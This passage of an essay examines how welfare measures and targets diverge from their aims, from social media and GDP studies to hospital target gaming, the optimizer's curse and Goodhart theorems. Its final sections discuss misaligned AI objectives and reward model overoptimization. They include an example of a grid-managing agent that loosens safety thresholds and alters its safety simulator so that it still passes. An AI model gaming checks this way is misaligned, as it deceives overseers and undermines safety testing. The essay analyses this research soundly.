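An objective-list theorist can explain why the cheerful drug is a poor substitute for visitors, since friendship and knowledge are on the list and sedation isn't. But an optimiser with such a list would produce those goods whether or not anyone cared for them, and might make residents take Italian lessons. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that nothing can be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her even when she was fully rational and aware of it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit suggested as a compromise that what is good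 for someone may be taking part in worthwhile activities and enjoying them. On this view, Italian lessons wouldn't benefit a resident who hates them, and the drug wouldn't give residents a good life just because they enjoyed it. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list and how much friendship is worth a given amount of learning.

Sen and Nussbaum developed the capability approach partly to avoid forcing goods on people. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to be well nourished or take part in local politics. In Sen's standard example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Money is a poor guide to capabilities, because a wheelchair user needs more of it than her neighbour to get to the same shop.

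An optimiser would therefore try to widen what people can do. If she simply counted options, she could succeed by stocking forty kinds of cereal. To avoid this, she would have to decide which opportunities are valuable, which again means writing a list. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play, while Sen preferred to leave the list to public discussion. On a strict reading, the manager has made the residents' lives better even if the minibus stays in the car park because they have nobody to go out with, but few of them would be grateful.

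Capabilities are also harder to observe than purchases or moods. Statisticians can see that a woman looks after her mother and has no job, but not whether she could have had one. Even if she could, she might have had to stop looking after her mother to take it.

### Paying for something that makes people worse off

Two studies of social media show how far market choices and welfare can diverge. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. The median answer was about $100. Among the users who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and compared them with the others.

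Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. Deactivating was therefore a substantial loss when measured by willingness to pay, but a small gain when measured by how people said they felt.

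Perhaps the users had misjudged what Facebook did for them. That would help explain why they asked for less money to give it up again after the four weeks, but the amount fell by at most 13%, so most of the gap remained. They may also have judged correctly and wanted something besides feeling good, such as keeping up with the news. A hedonist would call the deactivation an improvement, but someone who values knowledge for its own sake might not.

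In the other study, users can come out worse off by their own preferences without making any mistake. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023, with main samples that included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked each user how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Next they asked how much she would need if the other participating students at her university were also being paid to leave. Finally they asked whether she would want everyone's accounts deactivated, including her own, and whether she would pay for this or demand payment. They told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, and that their answers might lead to a real payment.

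| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if other participants are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would *pay* for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first row is the standard measure of what a free product is worth to its users. By that measure, both platforms do a great deal of good, but the third row is negative.

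A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a student's welfare is zero in a world without the app. Once all her friends are on it, using it leaves her at −£10 because it takes up her evenings, and staying off it leaves her at −£30 because she misses jokes and invitations. She will use the app, and would need £20 to give it up. If 1,000 students are in her position, an analyst will record a benefit of £20,000 from a product that has left them £10,000 worse off. The analyst has compared using the app with being left out, when the relevant comparison is with the app not existing. An app's measured value can therefore rise because it makes life harder for people who don't use it.

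The same subtraction, applied to the averages for TikTok, implies that being off the platform while others stay on it is about $79 worse over four weeks than everyone leaving together. The figure is rough because people elsewhere would still use TikTok after a deactivation at one university.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked 272 users the same questions about map apps, to see whether the method always produced a negative number. People still valued the maps highly when everyone would lose them. The study's weakest point is selection, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who declined probably like the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part.

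The two studies' results are not fully consistent. The Facebook users left while their friends stayed, so they should have felt worse if being left out hurts as much as the students expected. Instead, they felt slightly better. The platforms and age groups differ, but the students may also have overestimated how much they would miss, a possibility Bursztyn and colleagues allow for. The remedy depends on whether they did. Someone who overestimates the pain of leaving can find out by trying a month away, but someone who is really trapped needs her friends to leave with her.

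Other products may work the same way. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* summarises a survey in which 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would rather live in a world without them. The question was hypothetical, with no money at stake, so the result deserves less weight than the payments.

### What GDP leaves out

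Governments face the same choice of theory when they measure how a country is doing. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Because it uses market prices, it is related to the preference view, but it gives more weight to the preferences of people who spend more.

Much of what people care about has no price. GDP excludes unpaid care for children and disabled relatives, and makes no allowance for inequality, pollution or the depletion of natural resources (UN News, 2026). If two neighbours started paying each other for childcare instead of minding their own children, GDP would rise with no increase in the amount of childcare. GDP also captures little of the benefit or harm people get from free digital services. A platform's advertising revenue contributes to GDP whether its users enjoy the service or feel trapped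 by it.

GDP is still a useful measure of production, which is what economists designed it for. Output also pays for hospitals and schools, so a government that ignored it would soon do worse on the other measures too. But welfare doesn't always rise with output. Simon Kuznets, one of GDP's architects, warned that national income is a poor guide to a nation's welfare. *Counting What Counts*, the May 2026 report to the Secretary-General by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, notes that in Northern America output grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, while healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the pandemic.

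### Putting a price on life satisfaction

Another approach is to ask people how their lives are going. Since 2011, British statisticians have asked people to rate four things from 0 to 10: how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday, and how anxious they felt yesterday. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can use the answers in cost–benefit analysis.

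The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. The Treasury recommends valuing it at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the lower figure comes from the value the Treasury already placed on a year of life in full health, and the higher one comes from research on how much extra income it takes to raise a person's life satisfaction.

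Moving from unemployment into work is a natural use for this. A Scottish Government evaluation applied the Treasury's method to it, citing survey evidence that people who find work become more satisfied with their lives even after allowing for their higher income. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a scheme costs £1.7 million and gets 300 people into work a year earlier than they would have managed alone. If each gains half a point of life satisfaction for that year, the calculation is:

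300 people × 0.5 points × 1 year = 150 WELLBYs

150 × £13,000 = £1.95 million

The scheme passes by £250,000, before the analyst adds any effect on earnings or taxes. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the benefit is £1.5 million and the scheme fails by £200,000. At £16,000, it passes by £700,000. An official who reports only the middle figure would hide that the decision depends on which pricing method she trusts.

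The method has one clear advantage over willingness to pay, because half a point counts the same whether a rich or a poor person gains it. The objections are about what half a point means.

One person's 7 on the scale may be another's 5, and a person who recovers from an illness may raise her standard for a 7. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, makes a more technical objection. The numbers rank levels of satisfaction, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8. Suppose both people in one group answer 5, while two people in another answer 2 and 7. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If true satisfaction rises with the square of the answer, the averages become 25 and 26.5, and the second group is ahead. The paper shows that stretching the scale in this way could reverse many well-known findings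 about happiness.

Some of the stretching required is extreme, and people's answers do predict their later behaviour. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that the lower people score their satisfaction with a job, home or marriage, the more likely they are to leave it, and that the relationship is roughly linear. This suggests that the steps between scores are not wildly unequal, but the £13,000 figure depends on their being equal, which the finding does not show.

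Trivial things also affect people's answers. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives much lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics, a drop nearly as large as the one from losing a job. These random differences cancel out when every respondent gets the same questionnaire, but the effect of changing the questionnaire could be mistaken for a national calamity.

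The most serious objection to measuring welfare by life satisfaction is the one Sen made about the widows of Singur. People who have adapted to a bad situation may say they are satisfied with it, so a policy that relieves it will appear to do little good. HM Treasury attributed between a third and a half of the variation in well-being within a population to fixed factors, presumably genetic. Life satisfaction is useful for finding out that loneliness or a damp house hurts people more than its market price implies, but people's contentment is a bad reason to leave them without clean water.

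### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The UN's expert group avoided choosing a single theory of welfare, and its dashboard includes something that adherents of any theory could value. The 31 indicators cover life satisfaction, household income, loneliness, healthy life expectancy, reading and mathematics, air pollution, the share of wealth held by the richest 1% and greenhouse gas emissions, among others.

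A dashboard can reveal a problem that an average would hide, but it cannot rank two countries if one has cleaner air and the other less crime. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges this and recommends developing a few headline figures to publish alongside GDP, but it could not agree on which ones. Governments also disagree. In a paper circulated in September 2026, summarised by the United Nations (2026), some states wanted no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. The next phase of talks, led by Spain and Malaysia, is supposed to result in negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

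The experts described two possible measures. One takes household income per person and adjusts it up or down according to whether the country is more or less equal than a fixed reference level. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the figure if health, the environment or some other part of life falls short of a benchmark. Both require somebody to decide how much income a year of healthy life or a fairer distribution is worth. Equal weights, as in the UN's older Human Development Index, are easy to explain, but the experts call them "essentially arbitrary".

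For the broader index, they would prefer weights that reflect what people care about. This is the preference view again, and it has the same difficulty as before. People who have breathed smog all their lives may not say they would give up much for clean air, and an index built on their answers would then treat the smog as a minor loss.

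## Checking whether the measure still tracks the aim under pressure

Whichever idea of welfare an official adopts, she will probably end up maximising a proxy for it. The proxy may have been a good guide for years, but only while nobody was trying to raise it.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, raised this problem in 1975 while writing about attempts to control the money supply. Economists had found stable relationships between money and interest rates, but these broke down once the authorities relied on them. Goodhart concluded that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The popular version, "When a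 measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin a year earlier.

Goodhart's claim is about evidence because it describes a relationship that stops predicting what it used to predict. Campbell's is also about harm. A school that drills its pupils for a test may teach them less, as well as making the results harder to interpret. Strathern's version has no exceptions, and taken literally it is false, since some targets keep doing good even while people game them.

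### Four ways a measure comes apart from its aim

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind occurs whenever a measure is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, so his team will beat a random one. But he has selected for extreme height and not for speed or skill, so the players will be less exceptional at basketball than in height. Manheim and Garrabrant think only an exact measure can avoid this.

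In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Up to a point, a more expensive bottle of wine usually tastes better, but the most expensive bottle in the world may be a rare antique whose wine has turned to vinegar.

Causal failures happen when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the aim. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Similarly, a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them doesn't improve what the pupils have learned, though the teacher may well know this.

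In the adversarial kind of failure, other people have their own reasons to raise the score. A café that gives free cake to anyone who leaves a five-star review will climb the rankings without improving its coffee. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the bounty that British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and eventually there were more cobras than before.

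The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. The coach only needs to lower his expectations. The wine buyer should stay within the range where he has evidence, the teacher needs an experiment, and the café's customers need reviews that nobody can buy. According to *Embedded Agency*, the regressional kind tends to appear first as optimisation pressure rises, followed by the causal, the extremal and the adversarial. So a small pilot with little at stake can go well and still be almost no guide to how the measure will work in a national scheme. People have little reason to game a pilot, and an extremal failure may come without warning.

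### Why the winner usually disappoints

The regressional mechanism doesn't require cheating or a bad theory. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate, even when the estimates are right on average.

Write μ for an option's true value and V for the estimate of it, and suppose that each estimate's error averages zero. Let w be the option with the highest estimate (the winner) and b the option that is truly best. Then:

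V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because b is truly best, so μ(b) is at least μ(w). The second holds because w has the highest estimate. The right side is the error in the estimate of b, which averages zero because b is the same option however the estimates turn out. The left side is the winner's error, which can't be smaller than the right side, so its average is at least zero. The average is above zero whenever the errors can change which option wins.

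To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that n options are equally good, with a true value of zero, and that each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below some number v only if all n estimates are. If F(v) is the chance that a single estimate is below v, and f(v) is the corresponding density, the chance for the highest is F(v) multiplied by itself n times. The average of the highest estimate is then the integral of v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v), which gives:

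| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

Suppose a health authority is considering ten sites for an eye clinic. A clinic at any of them would find 200 cases of glaucoma a year, and the planners' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 cases. If the authority picks the site with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 231 cases on average. With 100 sites to choose from, it would be about 250. The clinic will still find 200 cases, so considering more sites has raised only the estimate. An auditor who didn't know this might report a shortfall of 50 cases and blame the clinic's manager.

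Real options differ in value, which reduces the disappointment. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper gave these overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it, so the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.) Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If all the estimates depend on one guess about how many older people live in the county, a wrong guess moves them together and doesn't favour one site over another.

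Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the typical value for options of that kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose sites find 200 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A careful survey with a standard error of 10 puts one site at 230, and a rough guess with a standard error of 40 puts another at 250. Each adjusted forecast keeps only a fraction of the estimate's difference from 200. That fraction is the variance between sites divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is 400/500 for the survey and 400/2,000 for the guess, so the adjusted forecasts are 224 and 210, and the surveyed site now ranks higher.

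The adjustment removes the predictable disappointment only if the planners know what is typical. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities it requires would come from. A simpler check is to measure the winner again with new data. The second measurement isn't biased in the winner's favour, because the planners didn't use it to choose the winner. Statisticians have the same problem when they compare many models on one set of test data. The winner looks better than it is, as de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) note in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*.

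A disappointing result is therefore not by itself a sign that the authority maximised the wrong thing or was wrong to maximise. If the estimates are equally reliable and the planners know nothing else about the sites, the site with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

### When harder selection backfires

The optimiser's curse makes the forecast too high, but it doesn't make the chosen option worse than the others. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study when selection does cause harm. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between measure and goal. They begin by assuming that the gap is independent of the goal. They then keep only the top-scoring fraction of the options, progressively shrink that fraction, and check whether higher scores still go with better results among the options that remain.

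They found that the answer depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Suppose a charity wants to thank its most generous supporter and looks through 100,000 handwritten records that a clerk has typed up. Nearly all the entries are correct to the penny, so the records are an excellent guide to who gives more. But the clerk has occasionally misplaced a decimal point, turning £50 into £5,000. The highest entry is then quite likely to be one of these errors, in which case the charity would thank someone who gave only £50.

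With normal errors this hardly ever happens, because errors many times the usual size practically never occur. With a power law, under which the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks comparatively slowly as the size grows, huge errors are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results are these:

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the gap | What happens to the goal as selection gets harsher |
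|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising, but the score says less and less about differences among the top options |
| Uniform, between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It rises, then levels off |
| Uniform, between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average for an option picked at random |
| Power law | Power law | It depends on which has the thicker tail |

In weak Goodhart, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls to about zero, so further selection is useless. In strong Goodhart, the correlation becomes negative and further selection is harmful. When both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes almost perfect at the top, because a very high score is then probably due to very high merit.

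The danger can start surprisingly early. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all the options, selection can backfire in the third case once the fraction kept falls to around √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would be delighted to have, that is roughly the top half. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and to select the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If both goal and gap are normal, by contrast, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful down to about one option in fifty billion. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a high correlation alone can't tell anyone whether a measure is safe to maximise. (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examines over-optimisation in trained AI systems.)

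The assumption that the goal and the gap are independent is often unrealistic, since the worst cafés have the most to gain from buying reviews. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the gap depends on the goal. The gap averages zero at every level of the goal but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. In this case, maximising the measure makes the goal worse without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also studied two cases in which the goal and the gap are not independent. In the first, both are normal but correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the gap, selecting on the measure keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between measure and goal still falls to zero among the highest scores. They call this "benign" Goodhart, and it means that optimising can still help after the correlation vanishes. In the second, the gap has a power-law tail and tends to be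 largest where the goal is lowest. Harder selection then drives the goal to the bottom of its range, which is worse than choosing at random. This happens faster when the gap's tail is thinner, so thicker tails aren't always more dangerous.

The definitions also changed between 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 version, "weak" Goodhart means that the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and "strong" Goodhart means that it falls to its minimum. A fall back to the average, which counted as strong in 2024, therefore counts as weak in 2025.

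The theorems establish that maximising a well-correlated measure can do harm, but finding out whether a particular target did harm requires looking at what happened. Neither paper provides evidence that the measures hospitals or schools use have thick-tailed gaps. That would be hard to check, because measuring the gap requires measuring the goal, and people use a proxy when they can't measure the goal. The theorems also mostly describe what happens in the limit, whereas a hospital manager has to decide what to do next year. And they concern selection from a fixed set of options, so they don't cover people changing their behaviour to score better, which is what most people mean by Goodhart's law.

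### American readmissions

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, since they keep careful records and deaths are hard to fake. American researchers have spent years arguing over the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Since October 2012, it has cut payments from Medicare, the public insurer for older people, to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. It first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission is often a sign that a hospital sent someone home too early or without proper instructions. But a hospital can also reduce readmissions by turning away people who need to come back, and readmissions can fall because more patients die at home.

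In a 2018 paper, Ankur Gupta and colleagues studied 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once the penalties were in force, while 30-day deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

Deaths might have been rising anyway. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues tested this the same year, using about eight million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme. It rose by a further 0.49 points after Congress passed the programme and by 0.52 points after the penalties began. The death rate among pneumonia patients also rose faster than before. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect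 if hospitals were keeping sick people out. But when the researchers counted deaths within 45 days of *admission*, they found no significant increase over the earlier trend for any of the three conditions.

Rohan Khera and colleagues, also in 2018, found that deaths after discharge had been rising among heart failure and pneumonia patients since well before the programme, and that the rate of increase did not change when the government announced or introduced it. Deaths in hospital were falling over the same years, so some patients who would once have died on the ward may have lived long enough to be discharged. Hospitals may also have stopped admitting milder cases, so the patients they did admit were sicker in ways the records don't capture.

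None of these studies had a randomised comparison, and I don't think they settle whether the programme killed anyone. The benefits are in doubt too.

Christopher Ody and colleagues found in 2019 that a change in billing software had let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient at about the time the programme began. This made patients look sicker on paper, so the adjusted readmission rates looked better. Allowing for the software change removed about half of the apparent improvement.

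### English waiting times

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studied the regime of "targets and terror" in the English National Health Service. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

Bevan and Hood compare this with Soviet planning, where three sorts of gaming were common. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so sensible factory directors avoided beating their targets by much. When everyone had the same target, those already doing better than it had a reason to slacken. Factories also neglected whatever the plan didn't measure, especially quality.

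The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine English NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that because family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, many practices refused to book appointments further ahead.

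Bevan and Hood worry that gaming spreads. Honest managers see what honesty costs them and begin to copy their less scrupulous colleagues. (Some people also come to care about the target itself, which is a form of value capture.)

A target can work even when people game it. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no star ratings, and found that long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. Some of the improvement was therefore real, even though some of the records were false.

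### The four-hour target

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target for the week was fined about $300 for each late patient, compared with the $140 it received per patient on average. Many departments installed screens that changed colour as a patient's time ran out. One medical student complained that staff no longer knew patients by their names or conditions, only by how long they had been there.

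Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the four-hour target affected patients. They couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target because it applied everywhere at once, and they couldn't compare waits before and after because there were no systematic data from before it. A graph of how long patients stay would normally be smooth, but the English one has a large spike just before four hours. They estimated what the smooth curve would have looked like without the target and treated the difference as its effect. They did the same for treatment and deaths.

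For this to work, the patients whom staff hurried to meet the deadline must resemble those they didn't hurry. If staff had hurried the healthiest patients, the target would appear to save lives when it had only changed who was in each group. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, but this comparison can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

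They estimate that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients whose stays it brought under four hours. The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, where the extra patients received little treatment, which suggests that many were admitted just to meet the target. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%.

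Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, partly because more patients had died of other causes by then. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that there were about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health, about what the NHS normally pays.

The evidence suggests that the shorter waits saved these lives, rather than the extra admissions. Deaths fell most among the groups of patients whose waits fell most. The fall was no larger when wards had more room and the target led to more admissions. An article on VoxEU acknowledges that this comparison doesn't prove causation. A separate English study of more than five million patients, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, fits the same explanation. It found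 one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived. According to Open Forum, researchers who followed 16 Australian hospitals found that a similar rule reduced overcrowding, but they couldn't tell whether it reduced deaths.

The four-hour target may have worked better than the readmission penalties, probably because waiting is itself dangerous for someone who is seriously ill. Shortening the wait therefore does some good even if the manager only wants to avoid a fine. But staying out of hospital isn't good for a patient who needs to be there. A target is safer when improving the measure helps bring about the aim than when the measure is only a sign of it.

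### Signs that a measure has come apart from its aim

Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports that it has met a target, all may be well, or the hospital may have neglected what nobody measures, met the letter of the target but not its purpose, or falsified the figures. Someone who sees only the reported score can't tell which of these happened.

The most useful check is a second measure of the same aim, preferably one that nobody is paid to improve. If a hospital's official waiting times improve while patients surveyed independently report waiting as long as before, the official figures probably no longer reflect how long patients wait. The second measure has to stay out of the bonus scheme, or it will eventually become unreliable too.

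Results that cluster just inside a threshold show that people are responding to the target. The response may be doing good, as the four-hour spike shows, so the next step is to find out what staff did with those cases in the last few minutes. It helps to ask them, because a nurse can often quickly explain what an analyst would take much longer to infer.

A sudden improvement is suspect if it coincides with a change in definitions, coding or who gets counted, as with the extra diagnoses on American hospital bills. Recalculating the new figures under the old rules will show how much of the improvement remains. Related activities without targets of their own, such as the follow-up appointments in Bristol, are also worth checking. The people who complain about them are often the first to notice a problem.

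When a measure is used to choose among many options, somebody should examine the few highest scorers by hand. Typing errors and bought reviews collect at the top of a ranking, so a random sample can look fine even when most of the top scores are wrong. If the top scorers look sound but keep falling short of their forecasts, the cause may just be the optimiser's curse. In that case the forecasts should be lowered, but the choices may still have been right. If the outcome the measure is meant to track gets worse as the score rises, lowering the forecasts won't help, and people should stop optimising for that measure.

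## Checking what a machine's objective leaves out

A measure can be accurate and still cover only part of what people value. A hospital manager with a waiting-time target may stop to comfort a frightened patient because she cares about things the target omits. A machine won't take such things into account unless somebody designs it to. Designers can't list everything they care about, so they need to know how much harm an incomplete objective can do.

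### How an incomplete objective goes wrong

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. She values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

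As a two-attribute example, suppose an app divides a student's ten free hours a week into a hours of piano practice and b hours with friends. Her true utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before, but the app maximises only practice.

| Hours of practice (a) | Hours with friends (b) | App's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
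| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 |

Between two and five hours of practice, the score and the student's utility rise together, so anyone who evaluated the app then would think it had the right objective. By eight hours, her utility has fallen back to its two-hour level, so a researcher who surveyed her only at those two points would find no change and might call the app harmless. As practice approaches ten hours, her utility falls without limit.

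Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can happen with any number of attributes, whichever ones the designer includes. The robot will eventually push the person's utility below any level you name if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. If practice and friends were perfect substitutes, so that utility was a + b, the app would do no harm, because the total would always be 10. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough to matter. If the student's parents insisted on two hours a week with friends, the app could at worst return her utility to 2.77.

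A minimum of this kind is an easy way to protect an attribute, but somebody has to know which attribute needs it. The theorem also describes a machine that never stops, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the harm will begin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A feed that maximises only revenue and engagement quality has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. When they simulated the feed, utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the objective.

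### Could a designer just say more?

Designers can describe their values in more detail, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much detail they would need. Its example is a software agent that manages an electricity grid and is judged by the number of power cuts and by whether it passes regular safety simulations. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can forbid either trick once she has thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. An incompetent agent would be harmless, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

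Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's values an objective must contain if a very capable machine is to maximise it safely. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as the machine becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome, because the objective must then rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

How large is this minimum in practice? In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% are safe, the chance that any particular outcome is achievable is one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome.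 But if safe outcomes are fairly common, it takes far less information to pick out one of them. (The true requirement could still be well above the minimum.)

The theorem also assumes that a machine can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning how good one outcome is. But people often generalise in this way, and machines can too. A second theorem allows for generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely lowers the minimum. Their argument requires that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable, which seems too strict.

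So I don't think they have shown that a safe objective would have to be impossibly long. They make a better case that fixing failures one at a time is unreliable, and that the danger grows with the machine's competence. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an objective containing very little information can still do some good if the machine pursues it only weakly, as the app did in its first three extra hours.

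### Over-optimising a reward model

Chatbots provide the best-studied example of an imperfect objective. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when developers push this too far. They used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised chatbots against the small models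 and then checked the answers with the large one, whose rating they called the gold score.

One method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model rated highest. As n grew, the small model's rating kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the distance between the optimised chatbot and the original, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score closely followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing.

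Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so the small model's errors must either have thicker tails or depend on the kind of answer, as in the harmful cases of Goodhart's law.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. A similar formula fits the results when GPT-4 judges the chatbot's answers.

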